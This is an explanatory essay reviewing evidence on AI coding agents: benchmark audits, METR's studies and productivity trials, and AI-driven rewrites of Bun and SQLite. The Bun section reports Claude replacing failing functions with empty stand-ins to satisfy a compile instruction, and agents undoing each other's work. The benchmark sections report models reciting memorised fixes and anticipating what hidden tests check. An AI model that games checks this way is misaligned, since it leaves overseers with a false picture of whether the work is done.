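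METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. Each model had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. If an agent forgot to check who owns the invoices but added the check a minute after a reviewer's one-line comment, METR's method would still count the original pull request as a failure, even though the mistake took up only a few minutes of the reviewer's time.

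METR also used only one benchmark and one agent set-up, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025, and METR says that later ones might do better. The study is therefore good evidence that a score of 60% does not mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues, but poor evidence of how often maintainers would reject the work of an agent in late 2026 with a person there to correct it.

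### Is the acceptance rate rising?

METR also found that the automated score rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' score. If that held up, benchmarks would exaggerate the rate of progress as well as present ability.

METR calls this result weak, and its breakdowns show why. In the table below, a positive number means the automated score rose faster. The standard error measures how far chance could have moved the estimate. As a rough rule, an estimate within two standard errors of zero is compatible with no difference.

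| Data used | Extra gain of the automated score (points a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, all three projects | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Only models that were the best when released | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The overall estimate is less than twice its standard error, and in scikit-learn the trend runs in the opposite direction. Leaving out GPT-5, the only model in the study that was not the best when it came out, cuts the estimate by more than half. GPT-5 was released late in the period and wrote code that maintainers disliked, so it pulls down the end of the trend line. Because the trend depends so heavily on one of five models, it is weak evidence about models in general.

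The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?*, which also seems to have circulated as "Are LLM merge rates not getting better?", draws a much stronger conclusion from the same data. It looks only at the maintainers' decisions. The blogger thought the points looked like one step up in late 2024 followed by a flat line, and he tested this against METR's gentle upward slope.

He used leave-one-out cross-validation, which meant removing each model in turn, fitting a line to the other four, and using it to predict the missing result. The Brier score measures the squared error of these predictions, so lower is better. The slope scored 0.0129, the step 0.0117, and a flat line 0.0100. He concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

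The scores are much closer together than they look. Their square roots give typical errors of about 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, so the flat line's error was less than 1.5 points smaller than the slope's. That comparison uses five imprecise data points. For example, if maintainers accept 30% of a model's patches on 95 tasks, the adjusted figure could easily be 14 points too high or too low.

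With so little data, this method also tends to favour the simplest line, because a slope fitted to four noisy points can predict the fifth badly. The flat line also predicted better than the step, although the author believes there may have been a step up in 2024. If this result proved that nothing improved in 2025, it would also prove that nothing improved in 2024. A better reading is that five models are too few to show whether acceptance rates were rising.

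At the end of the post, its author responds to people who told him that the models released after METR's data ended were a step up. He replies that people had said the same throughout 2025, and that nobody had yet measured acceptance rates for the newer models as carefully as METR had for the earlier ones. The lack of measurements is a good reason to want another study, but it does not justify the claim that progress had stopped.

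### Leaked answers and faulty tests

OpenAI's audit, published on 23 February 2026, found two kinds of fault in SWE-bench Verified. Some push scores up and some push them down.

The auditors took the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). That is 16% of the whole benchmark, before counting any faults in the 362 problems they did not audit. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

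In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the fix. For example, one task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and its tests require a new function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. A model that solves the problem but gives the function a different name gets no credit.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the task description didn't mention. One such task came from a pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, that fixed three issues. The benchmark describes only one of them but runs the tests for all three, so OpenAI's models often fixed the described issue and failed the tests for the other two.

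Leaked answers, the contamination that Fodor objects to, raise scores instead. To look for leaks, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the approach to get them to reproduce details from memory. All three did so for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the username task from Django, along with the two corrected lines, when given only the task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from another fix word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a third fix.

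Reciting an answer proves that a model has seen it, but the model might have solved the problem anyway. The username fix, for example, is so simple that a good model would probably have found it without having seen it. OpenAI reports that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but does not estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

The two faults also make each other worse. One Django task requires a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that a setting of that name had appeared in Django around version 4.1, and wrote that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. A capable model with no memory of Django's history would probably have failed, so tasks like this one measure whether a model has seen the answer more than whether it can program.

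By the time of the audit, this had made small improvements almost meaningless. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 30 tasks. OpenAI had identified 31 tasks as almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved all of them. Earlier models may also have solved some of the 31, so leaks may not explain the whole gain, but it is impossible to tell from the score alone how much they explain.

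The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to drop the test, because leaked answers can make its rivals look better. The audit still deserves a good deal of trust, because OpenAI named a few of the faulty tasks and others can look them up in the public benchmark. Some of the clearest evidence of leaks also came from OpenAI's own model.

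Maintainers in METR's study reviewed patches that had failed the automated tests on 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This does not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's finding about faulty tests, because OpenAI deliberately picked problems that models often failed and asked whether the tests could reject a correct fix, not whether they had rejected a particular one. METR's sample was also small, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%.

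### The replacement had faults too

In February, OpenAI recommended that companies switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

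An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and marked 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Nobody reviewed the tasks the filter passed over, so some of those may also have faults.

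The earlier audit had found many of the same faults, such as tests that accept only one way of writing the code and descriptions that omit something the tests require. Some descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. All of these faults lower scores. But OpenAI also found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents and the researcher found it in 4.1%.

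Even if 30% of the tasks are broken, the models' true ability may not be higher than their scores. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% are sound, it must have passed broken tasks making up at least 10% of the benchmark, even if it solved every sound one. It might have guessed what the tests required, remembered the answer or benefited from a test that checked too little. OpenAI found some leaks, though they were fewer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model recited a complete fix.

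The audit casts less doubt on the rise in scores than on the scores themselves. The best pass rate rose 57 percentage points in eight months, from 23.3%. Even if the earlier model had failed every broken task and the later one had passed them all, that would account for only 30 points, and the other 27 would have to come from sound tasks. Memorization and better tools around the model could each explain part of those 27 points. On SWE-bench Verified, however, broken tasks alone could easily explain the six-point rise.

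### Two rewrites in Rust

A demonstration avoids some of these problems. Someone gives AI a large piece of real work and publishes the resulting software, so other people can use it and see whether it works in practice. In each of two demonstrations from 2026, AI rewrote a well-known program in the programming language Rust and the new version passed its tests, but the two projects ended very differently.

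Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust, another language, can prevent many of these mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how AI translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days while he was the only engineer supervising. He used an early version of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

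Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the busiest times, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and two others looked for reasons why it was wrong. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, because Sumner thinks an AI that has written some code is biased towards getting it accepted, just as a person is.

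It went wrong several times. Two minutes into the full run, some agents began undoing each other's work, and Sumner had to forbid the commands they were using. Later he told Claude to get all the parts to compile into a program that could run, and Claude replaced some failing functions with empty stand-ins. That met the literal instruction but would have left Bun useless, so he changed the reviewers' instructions to make them reject such workarounds. Both times, a person noticed the mistake and changed the process.

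The finished code passed Bun's entire test suite on six platforms. On one version of Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted tests to make the code pass. He measured the new version as 2% to 5% faster and says it fixes 128 bugs from the last version written in Zig.

Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June. Sumner's account is the main source for all this, but outsiders can check some of it. Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program on his own computer and found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun. As of July, people who used Bun directly could get the Rust version only as a test build.

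The test suite, though large, missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a single line both checked a condition and did some necessary work. Zig ran the line every time, but Rust dropped it from the version that users get, so a feature that updates a web page while a developer edits it stopped working in some projects. METR's maintainers found a similar problem on a much smaller scale, in patches that passed the tests but were still wrong.

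The next day, Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, published a critical reply, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He recalls that when Sumner joined the Zig community, he eagerly took on problems he was not yet equipped to solve and produced mediocre engineering. Kelley has a stake in this, since Zig has lost a famous project. But if he is right about the old code, some of the 128 fixes may reflect how much there was to fix. The improvement would then be less impressive, though the translation would still be real.

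### The database that was 20,000 times slower

The other program was SQLite, a small database. gu-log's *Your LLM Isn't Writing Correct Code* (8 March 2026) reports that a programmer who posts as @KatanaLarp compared the original with a version that AI had rewritten in Rust. The new version compiled, passed all its tests and could read and write SQLite's files. But it took 20,171 times as long to look up a record by its primary key, the unique number that identifies it. People often quote the result as 2,000 times slower, which understates it by a factor of ten.

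If the original takes a tenth of a millisecond for such a lookup, the rewrite takes two seconds. A website that does several lookups for each visitor would be unusable at that speed. Both programs return the right record, so both would pass a test that checks only the answer. A database can find a record by reading every row until it reaches the right one, or it can use an index to go almost straight there, and the speed gap grows with the size of the table. Whatever the exact cause here, the tests cannot have included a sensible limit on lookup time.

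The two results do not contradict each other. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* argues that the most important question about any long task for AI is whether there is a "test oracle", a dependable way to check the result. Sumner had a good one in Bun's mature test suite, which people had built up over years to catch actual faults, including memory leaks and problems under heavy load. Because the tests were written in TypeScript instead of Zig, they worked on the Rust version without changes.

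It matters who writes the tests, because an AI that misunderstands what a program should do can put the same misunderstanding into its tests. In *Building SQLite with a small swarm*, a programmer describes having Claude, Codex and Gemini build a database like SQLite in about 19,000 lines. It passed 282 tests, all written by AI. He did not run SQLite's official tests because he was certain it would fail them. A reader quickly found that the program wrongly produced "NULLhello" when it joined a missing value to the word "hello".

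The SQLite measurement is also at least two months older than the Bun port, and Sumner used a model that was not yet public. Some of the difference may come from a better model, some from better tests, and some from an expert who knew the old code and watched the work. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations. Someone would have to give the same model the same program several times, with and without the good tests.

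### How often, and at what cost

The Bun port shows that AI can translate half a million lines of working software, but not how often such an attempt would succeed. Sumner did not expect his port to work, and if it had failed, he might never have written about it. Failures can also be publicized selectively, since a database 20,000 times slower than the original makes a better story than one that is slightly worse. Even if the Bun port had been picked at random from such projects, one success would be compatible with a success rate of 5% or 95%.

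Other people would have had trouble repeating the rewrite at first. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz recounts that US export controls had made Fable unavailable when he met Sumner.

The task also suited AI unusually well because the old program already defined almost everything the new one should do. Nobody had to interview customers or choose between features. Moving code from one language to another is real engineering work, included on MIT's list, and there is a lot of it. But it is very different from the invoice button example, where the hard questions come before anyone writes code.

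Sumner puts the cost of the AI at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or roughly 31 cents per line of the old code. This excludes his own time and the work after the merge, which included 11 rounds of security review. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same by hand, but nobody tried, so there is no measured time to compare with his 11 days. He also says that Bun would never have spent that year and would realistically have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time, so the port did not save the company three engineers' salaries.

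## Whether AI makes individual developers faster

A randomised trial provides the comparison that the Bun port lacked. It randomly assigns which developers may use AI, or which tasks they may use it for. With enough developers or tasks, the two groups will be similar in other ways, so a large difference in their times is probably due to the AI.

The first trials found large gains. Peng and colleagues (2023) had 95 developers write a web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub's Copilot finished about 56% faster. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 21% to 89%. GitHub's own researchers ran this trial. In *Vibe Coding*, a review of the evidence, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) point out that the result of this single two-hour exercise became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature they collected.

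Cui and colleagues instead studied 4,867 developers doing ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. They found that access to Copilot raised the number of tasks completed per week by 26%. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the true gain could plausibly lie between 6% and 46%. According to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), less experienced developers gained the most. Both trials tested autocomplete. Cui and colleagues counted tasks without timing them, so their measure would also rise if developers split their work into smaller pieces without getting faster.

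### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

METR's trial of February to June 2025 had the opposite result. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract. METR recruited 16 developers with moderate AI experience, who worked on mature open-source projects they had known for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

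The trial randomised tasks instead of people, so every developer worked under both conditions and one unusually quick developer could not skew the comparison much. The developers also needed to do these tasks anyway, which makes the trial more realistic than a set exercise.

In METR's study, tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to shorten tasks by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

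The developers' opinion had understandably changed by only four points after months of practice, because each developer did each task once and couldn't compare his time on it with and without AI. Their failure to notice the slowdown may also have contributed to it. METR allowed AI on half the tasks but did not require it, so a developer who noticed that it was slowing him down could have stopped using it.

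Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, thinks the developers' inexperience with AI explains part of the slowdown. He also reports that, among the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI, pull requests added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Some of the extra time may therefore have gone into larger changes. The 19% figure overstates the loss if the extra lines were useful tests, but understates it if they were padding that someone has to maintain.

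The trial is good evidence that early-2025 AI tools could slow experts working on code they know well without their noticing. It is weak evidence about beginners or people working on unfamiliar code, who have more to learn from an AI. The confidence interval for the slowdown barely excludes zero, so the true effect may have been very small. The gap between perceived and measured speed is better supported, because even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers were too optimistic by about 20 percentage points.

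### A minus sign that means less time

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had already moved on to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR again chose at random which tasks developers could use AI for.

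The table shows how much the time per task changed when METR allowed AI. A plus sign means tasks took longer, and a minus sign means they took less time. The last column converts the change into speed, so 1.22 means 22% more work per hour.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
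| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

When METR describes the returning developers as having "a speedup of -18%", it must mean that their tasks took 18% less time with AI. The minus sign is easy to misread as a slowdown, but METR introduces these figures as "some evidence for speedup" and writes the slowdown of early 2025 with plus signs, as an interval of +2% to +39%.

Several summaries nevertheless present −18% as an 18% slowdown. Michels and colleagues write that the second trial left the estimate for the original group "essentially unchanged". Their results table lists the first trial as "−19% (slowdown)", using the minus sign for slower work, but copies METR's −18% without changing its sign. METR's minus sign means that tasks took less time. On these estimates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with AI in the first trial and about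 82 minutes for the same group in the second.

This error also affects their main conjecture, which is that AI saves time on new code and saves less, or costs time, on mature codebases. If that were right, METR's new developers should have saved more time than the returning ones, because METR recruited them partly from younger and smaller projects. Instead, the returning developers, who came from mature projects, saved more. The intervals overlap too much for this result to refute the conjecture, but the second trial doesn't support it.

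Other people exaggerated in the opposite direction. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes posts claiming that METR had now shown an 18% productivity boost. He replies that METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable result. The 18% estimate also comes from only ten people, and its interval includes a 9% slowdown.

The change between the trials is better supported than the speedup itself. A rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent suggests that chance alone would produce a swing from +19% to −18% only about one time in 40. The estimates are not quite independent, since the ten returning developers also took part in the first trial, and the six who did not return may have differed from them. Better tools are only one possible cause of the change, because by the second trial the returning developers also had more practice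 with AI and were bringing METR different tasks.

### The developers and tasks that went missing

A trial like this can only measure work that developers agree to do without AI, and by late 2025 many no longer wanted to work without it. After reviewing the resulting distortions, METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speedup.

Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. These developers expected the most from AI. If they were even partly right, the trial left out some of the largest gains and made AI look less helpful than it was.

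Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has work that would take 100 hours without AI. AI saves 6% on 80 of those hours and cuts the remaining 20-hour task to two hours. All the work would take him about 77 hours with AI, a saving of 23%. If he keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, METR will record a saving of 6%.

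METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. This probably made both problems worse, since someone might put up with slow work for $150 an hour but not for $50. METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more than the pay.

Even after submitting a task, some developers were less likely to finish it if they had to work without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. METR does not estimate how this affected the result. The unfinished tasks most likely also hid part of AI's advantage, because people tend to abandon tasks that are going slowly, and abandoned tasks are left out of the average time for work without AI.

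The remaining problems could push the estimate either way. Some developers switched to other work while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long the first task had taken. Counting all the waiting time would make AI look too slow, while leaving out time spent checking on the agent would make it look too fast. The quality of the work also differed between the two conditions. A quick, careless fix made with AI exaggerates the gain, while one with better tests and documentation hides some of it. Some developers also chose tasks that suited AI agents, which would raise the measured gain above what AI would have saved on their earlier work.

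In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) re-analysed METR's published data to see how much the missing work might matter. The speedup was 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most was 25% faster. These differences make METR's explanation more plausible, because they suggest that developers can partly tell which tasks AI will help with, and those are the tasks they would keep back.

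TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those in the sample with the largest gains. This raised the speedup to about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favoured AI and did not offer the figure as a best guess. The figure could still be too low, because the method can only fill the gaps with effects observed in the trial, and cutting a task from 20 hours to two would be a far larger effect than any of those.

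Giving everyone the same tasks prevents people from withholding the ones they would rather do with AI. Anthropic did this in a January 2026 trial, described by Michels and colleagues, in which 52 mostly junior engineers did exercises with Trio, a Python library. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz about the exercises. The exercises involved learning something new, so they are weak evidence about routine work. But an engineer who understands less of her own code may lose the time she saved when she has to fix it, and timing only the original task would miss that.

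### Speed and value

Even if all these problems were solved and a trial measured exactly how much time AI saves on each task, it would not show how much more a developer's work is worth, because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks quicker.

Suppose a developer at the billing company spends 40 hours a week on customer features, and each hour is worth one unit to the firm. AI does not help her with these features, but it lets her build internal dashboards ten times as fast. She now spends 36 hours on features and four on dashboards that would have taken 40 hours without AI. The whole week's work would have taken 76 hours by hand, so she can truthfully say that AI has made her 1.9 times as fast.

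But she had never built these dashboards by hand, because an hour of that work produced only 0.15 units of value. The dashboards that would have taken her 40 hours by hand are therefore worth six units. With the 36 units from features, that makes her week worth 42 units to the firm instead of 40, so a tenfold speedup on low-value work raised the value of her week by 5%.

METR (2026) set out the general rule in May that the speedup on the tasks a person used to do is the smallest measure, the gain in value is larger, and the speedup on the tasks she does now is the largest. For the developer above, the three figures are 1, 1.05 and 1.9. She could have kept doing only her old work, so the value of her output should rise by at least the speedup on that work. Her old tasks were the best use of her time without AI, so producing the same extra value by building dashboards by hand would have taken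 her longer than producing it with more features, which is why 1.9 overstates the gain in value.

The rule assumes that people spend their time sensibly. Kwa doubts that they always do, because writing code with AI is often fun. If the developer built dashboards that nobody needed, her value gain could be negative however fast she built them. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call tasks "Cadillac tasks" when the time saved greatly exceeds the value gained. Kwa's examples from METR's staff include building a tool that charts the dependencies among all the tasks in a project, and redoing an entire project's statistics for a single check.

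Large time savings can also produce a much smaller gain in output when they apply to only part of a job. METR discusses an estimate, based on conversations with Claude, that AI cuts the time for the tasks people bring to it by 80%, a fivefold speedup. Because those tasks make up a small share of all work, the estimate implies only about 17% more output. METR thinks even this is probably too high, because the calculation extends the savings on people's particular requests to whole groups of related tasks.

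### What people report

METR asked about speed and value separately in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these questions, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with 2.5 times expected by March 2027.

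The gap between speed and value is consistent with the dashboard example, although METR had expected it to be larger. METR's own example is an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The website alone would let her report a 3.9-fold speedup, even if hardly anyone needed it.

Both medians are respondents' own estimates, not measurements. In a trial in early 2025, METR compared how much developers thought AI had sped them up with how long they had actually taken, and the developers had overestimated by about 40 percentage points. If the survey's respondents overestimated their speed in the same proportion, a threefold gain would be about twofold. They may be better judges than the developers in the trial because they have had more practice with AI, or worse ones because agents make it harder to keep track of time.

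METR's own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group in the survey. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR weakly favours the explanation that this made their answers more accurate. It might equally have made them too cautious, or AI may help less with the work they do. METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

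Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey, and those who answer a long survey about AI may have stronger opinions about it than those who ignore it. Only 87 of the 349 respondents were software engineers. The survey is therefore better evidence that people distinguish between speed and value than of how much a typical developer gains in either.

### What the transcripts record

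Another approach estimates time savings from transcripts instead of asking people how much time they saved. METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts by hand. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message.

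The results ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times faster, depending on the person. METR calls these figures a soft upper bound. They cover only the tasks that people chose to give to Claude Code, and some of those tasks would never have been worth doing by hand. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, such work made up almost half of the estimated time.

The model also tended to overestimate how long work takes without AI, though its estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the 34 staff estimates METR checked them against. When METR asked several staff members how much faster they had been with AI, all gave figures lower than the model's. The measured time with AI may also be too low, because half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing would not be counted.

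The person with the highest figure had the most agents running at once, an average of 2.3, not counting helpers those agents started. The others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR's trials timed one issue at a time, so they may have missed gains from running several agents at once. But a developer with three agents running may be giving two of them work that doesn't matter much.

METR uses a simple example to show why AI speeds up a whole job less than it speeds up coding. A researcher spends four hours coding with Claude Code, which makes her four times as fast, and four hours in meetings, which AI doesn't shorten. Without AI, the same work would have taken 20 hours instead of eight, so she is 2.5 times as fast overall.

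That figure applies to the work she does now. Before AI, she might also have spent four hours coding and four in meetings, but she produced much less code. With AI, that old day's work would take one hour of coding and four of meetings, or five hours instead of eight, so she is only 1.6 times as fast on her old work. According to METR's rule, her value gain should lie between 1.6 and 2.5.

One standard economic model puts it at exactly 2. The Cobb-Douglas model, which Kwa uses, multiplies the amounts of the two kinds of work, each raised to the power of its share of working time:

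value = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Code has quadrupled and other work has not changed, so value doubles (4^0.5 = 2). The model assumes code and other work are partial substitutes. If each new piece of code needed its own meeting before anyone could use it, the gain would be much smaller.

Kwa applies the same formula to Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. If coding previously took half their time, each researcher's output would have risen by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The estimate falls to roughly 2 if AI writes longer code for the same function, as it may have in METR's first trial, and also helps less with the code that matters most. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and says that some of his colleagues at METR disagree. His calculation shows how much smaller the gain in value can be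 than the gain in code, but it starts from a count of lines, which may not measure useful work.

### The tools of late 2026

Employees at AI companies now report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, their estimate was about half that. METR reviewed the polls for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It considered them very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

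Anthropic's progress offers a rough check. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Progress also depends on computing power, so individual researchers could be more than twice as productive. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which researchers must become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research. By that formula, a twelvefold gain in productivity would raise the pace almost fourfold, which is above METR's range. The formula is only one person's estimate, and some people at Anthropic may not have used the best model. Still, a twofold gain in the pace of progress would be hard to reconcile with a twelvefold gain in the value of each person's work, and much easier to reconcile with a twelvefold speedup on the tasks that people now choose to do with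 AI.

Newer trials avoid some of the problems that spoiled METR's second one. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a test in which engineers at one company did every type of task once with an agent and once by hand, switching between morning and afternoon. The test included too few engineers to support a general conclusion.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) gave all participants eight working hours to make the same model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group had achieved after eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

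Nobody could hold back a task in this trial, and nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason developers had refused to take part in the earlier one. But the 1.8 therefore compares one AI model with another, not AI with working by hand, and it can't be multiplied by the 1.22 from METR's returning developers, who had older tools and different work. The task also suits AI better than most tasks in a billing system do, because a script's running time is easy to measure and an agent can keep trying changes until it falls.

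A tool can save an employee time without doing the job as well as the employee would. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its staff. A developer can still work faster with such a model if correcting its flawed draft takes less time than writing her own.

METR thought in February that AI was probably saving developers more time than it had a year earlier, and the November pilot suggests that newer models have since increased the gain, at least on tasks with a clear score. Most developers who choose to use the agents of late 2026 are therefore probably faster on the tasks they give them. These studies don't support a single number for how much faster AI makes developers in general, whether 18% or 12 times.

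## Whether more code becomes more software

A developer can work faster without her firm producing more software. Companies often quote the share of their code that AI writes, but this is weak evidence of either faster work or more software. Google says AI writes 75% of its code, and Anthropic says Claude writes over 80% of the code it merges. These figures are self-reported, and both companies sell AI coding tools.

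Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the code does not measure how much more a team gets done. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day by hand. If AI now writes 80 of them and the team writes 20, AI's share is 80% and the team saves most of its writing time. If the team still writes 100 lines and AI adds 400, AI's share is also 80%, but the team saves no time and has five times as much new code to maintain.

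Writing code is also only part of the job. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − P) + P / S)

P is the share of the total time that this part used to take, and S is how many times faster it has become. If coding takes 30% of a team's time and AI does 80% of the coding instantly, a fifth of the coding time remains, so S is 5. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 70 + 6 = 76, and the team can produce about a third more in the same time. If AI did all of the coding, the team could produce only 43% more, because the other 70 hours would remain.

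The 30% figure for time spent coding is an assumption. In the review that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, coding took between 9% and 61% of developers' time, and over that range the same 80% share would raise output by 8% to 95%. Checking the AI's code also takes time. If it takes a quarter of the hours saved, the work takes 82 hours instead of 76, and the gain in output falls from 32% to 22%.

### From commits to releases

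Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers measures what happens at each step between writing code and issuing a release. Developers often take up a new tool when they are busy, so simply comparing adopters with everyone else would credit AI with the effects of a busy spell. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran a matched event study, pairing each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier and comparing how the two developers' activity changed. They chose matches from the previous year because developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

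The study also tested its method on two products without AI, a paid GitHub subscription and Docker, a tool for packaging software. Adoption of each was followed by a burst of activity that soon faded. The subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker was followed by a lasting 23% increase. Even if that entire increase came from developers adopting Docker during busy spells, such spells would explain only about a fifth of the 109% rise in commits that followed the adoption of interactive AI agents, which work alongside the developer.

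| Measure | All three generations of tools | Interactive agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +1,630% | +741% |
| Commits | +180% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +150% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +50% | +26% |
| Releases | +30% | +20% |

The two columns cover different sets of tools, so the 741% increase in code is not directly comparable with the 30% increase in releases. The first column adds the separate effects of autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents (36 + 109 + 34 for commits). The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the total does not describe any one group of developers.

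The 30% increase in releases also leaves out autonomous agents, because they cannot issue a release, while the 180% increase in commits includes them. A fairer comparison uses one generation of tools at a time. Autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, and interactive agents raised commits by 109% and releases by 20%, so in both cases releases still rose less than a third as much as commits.

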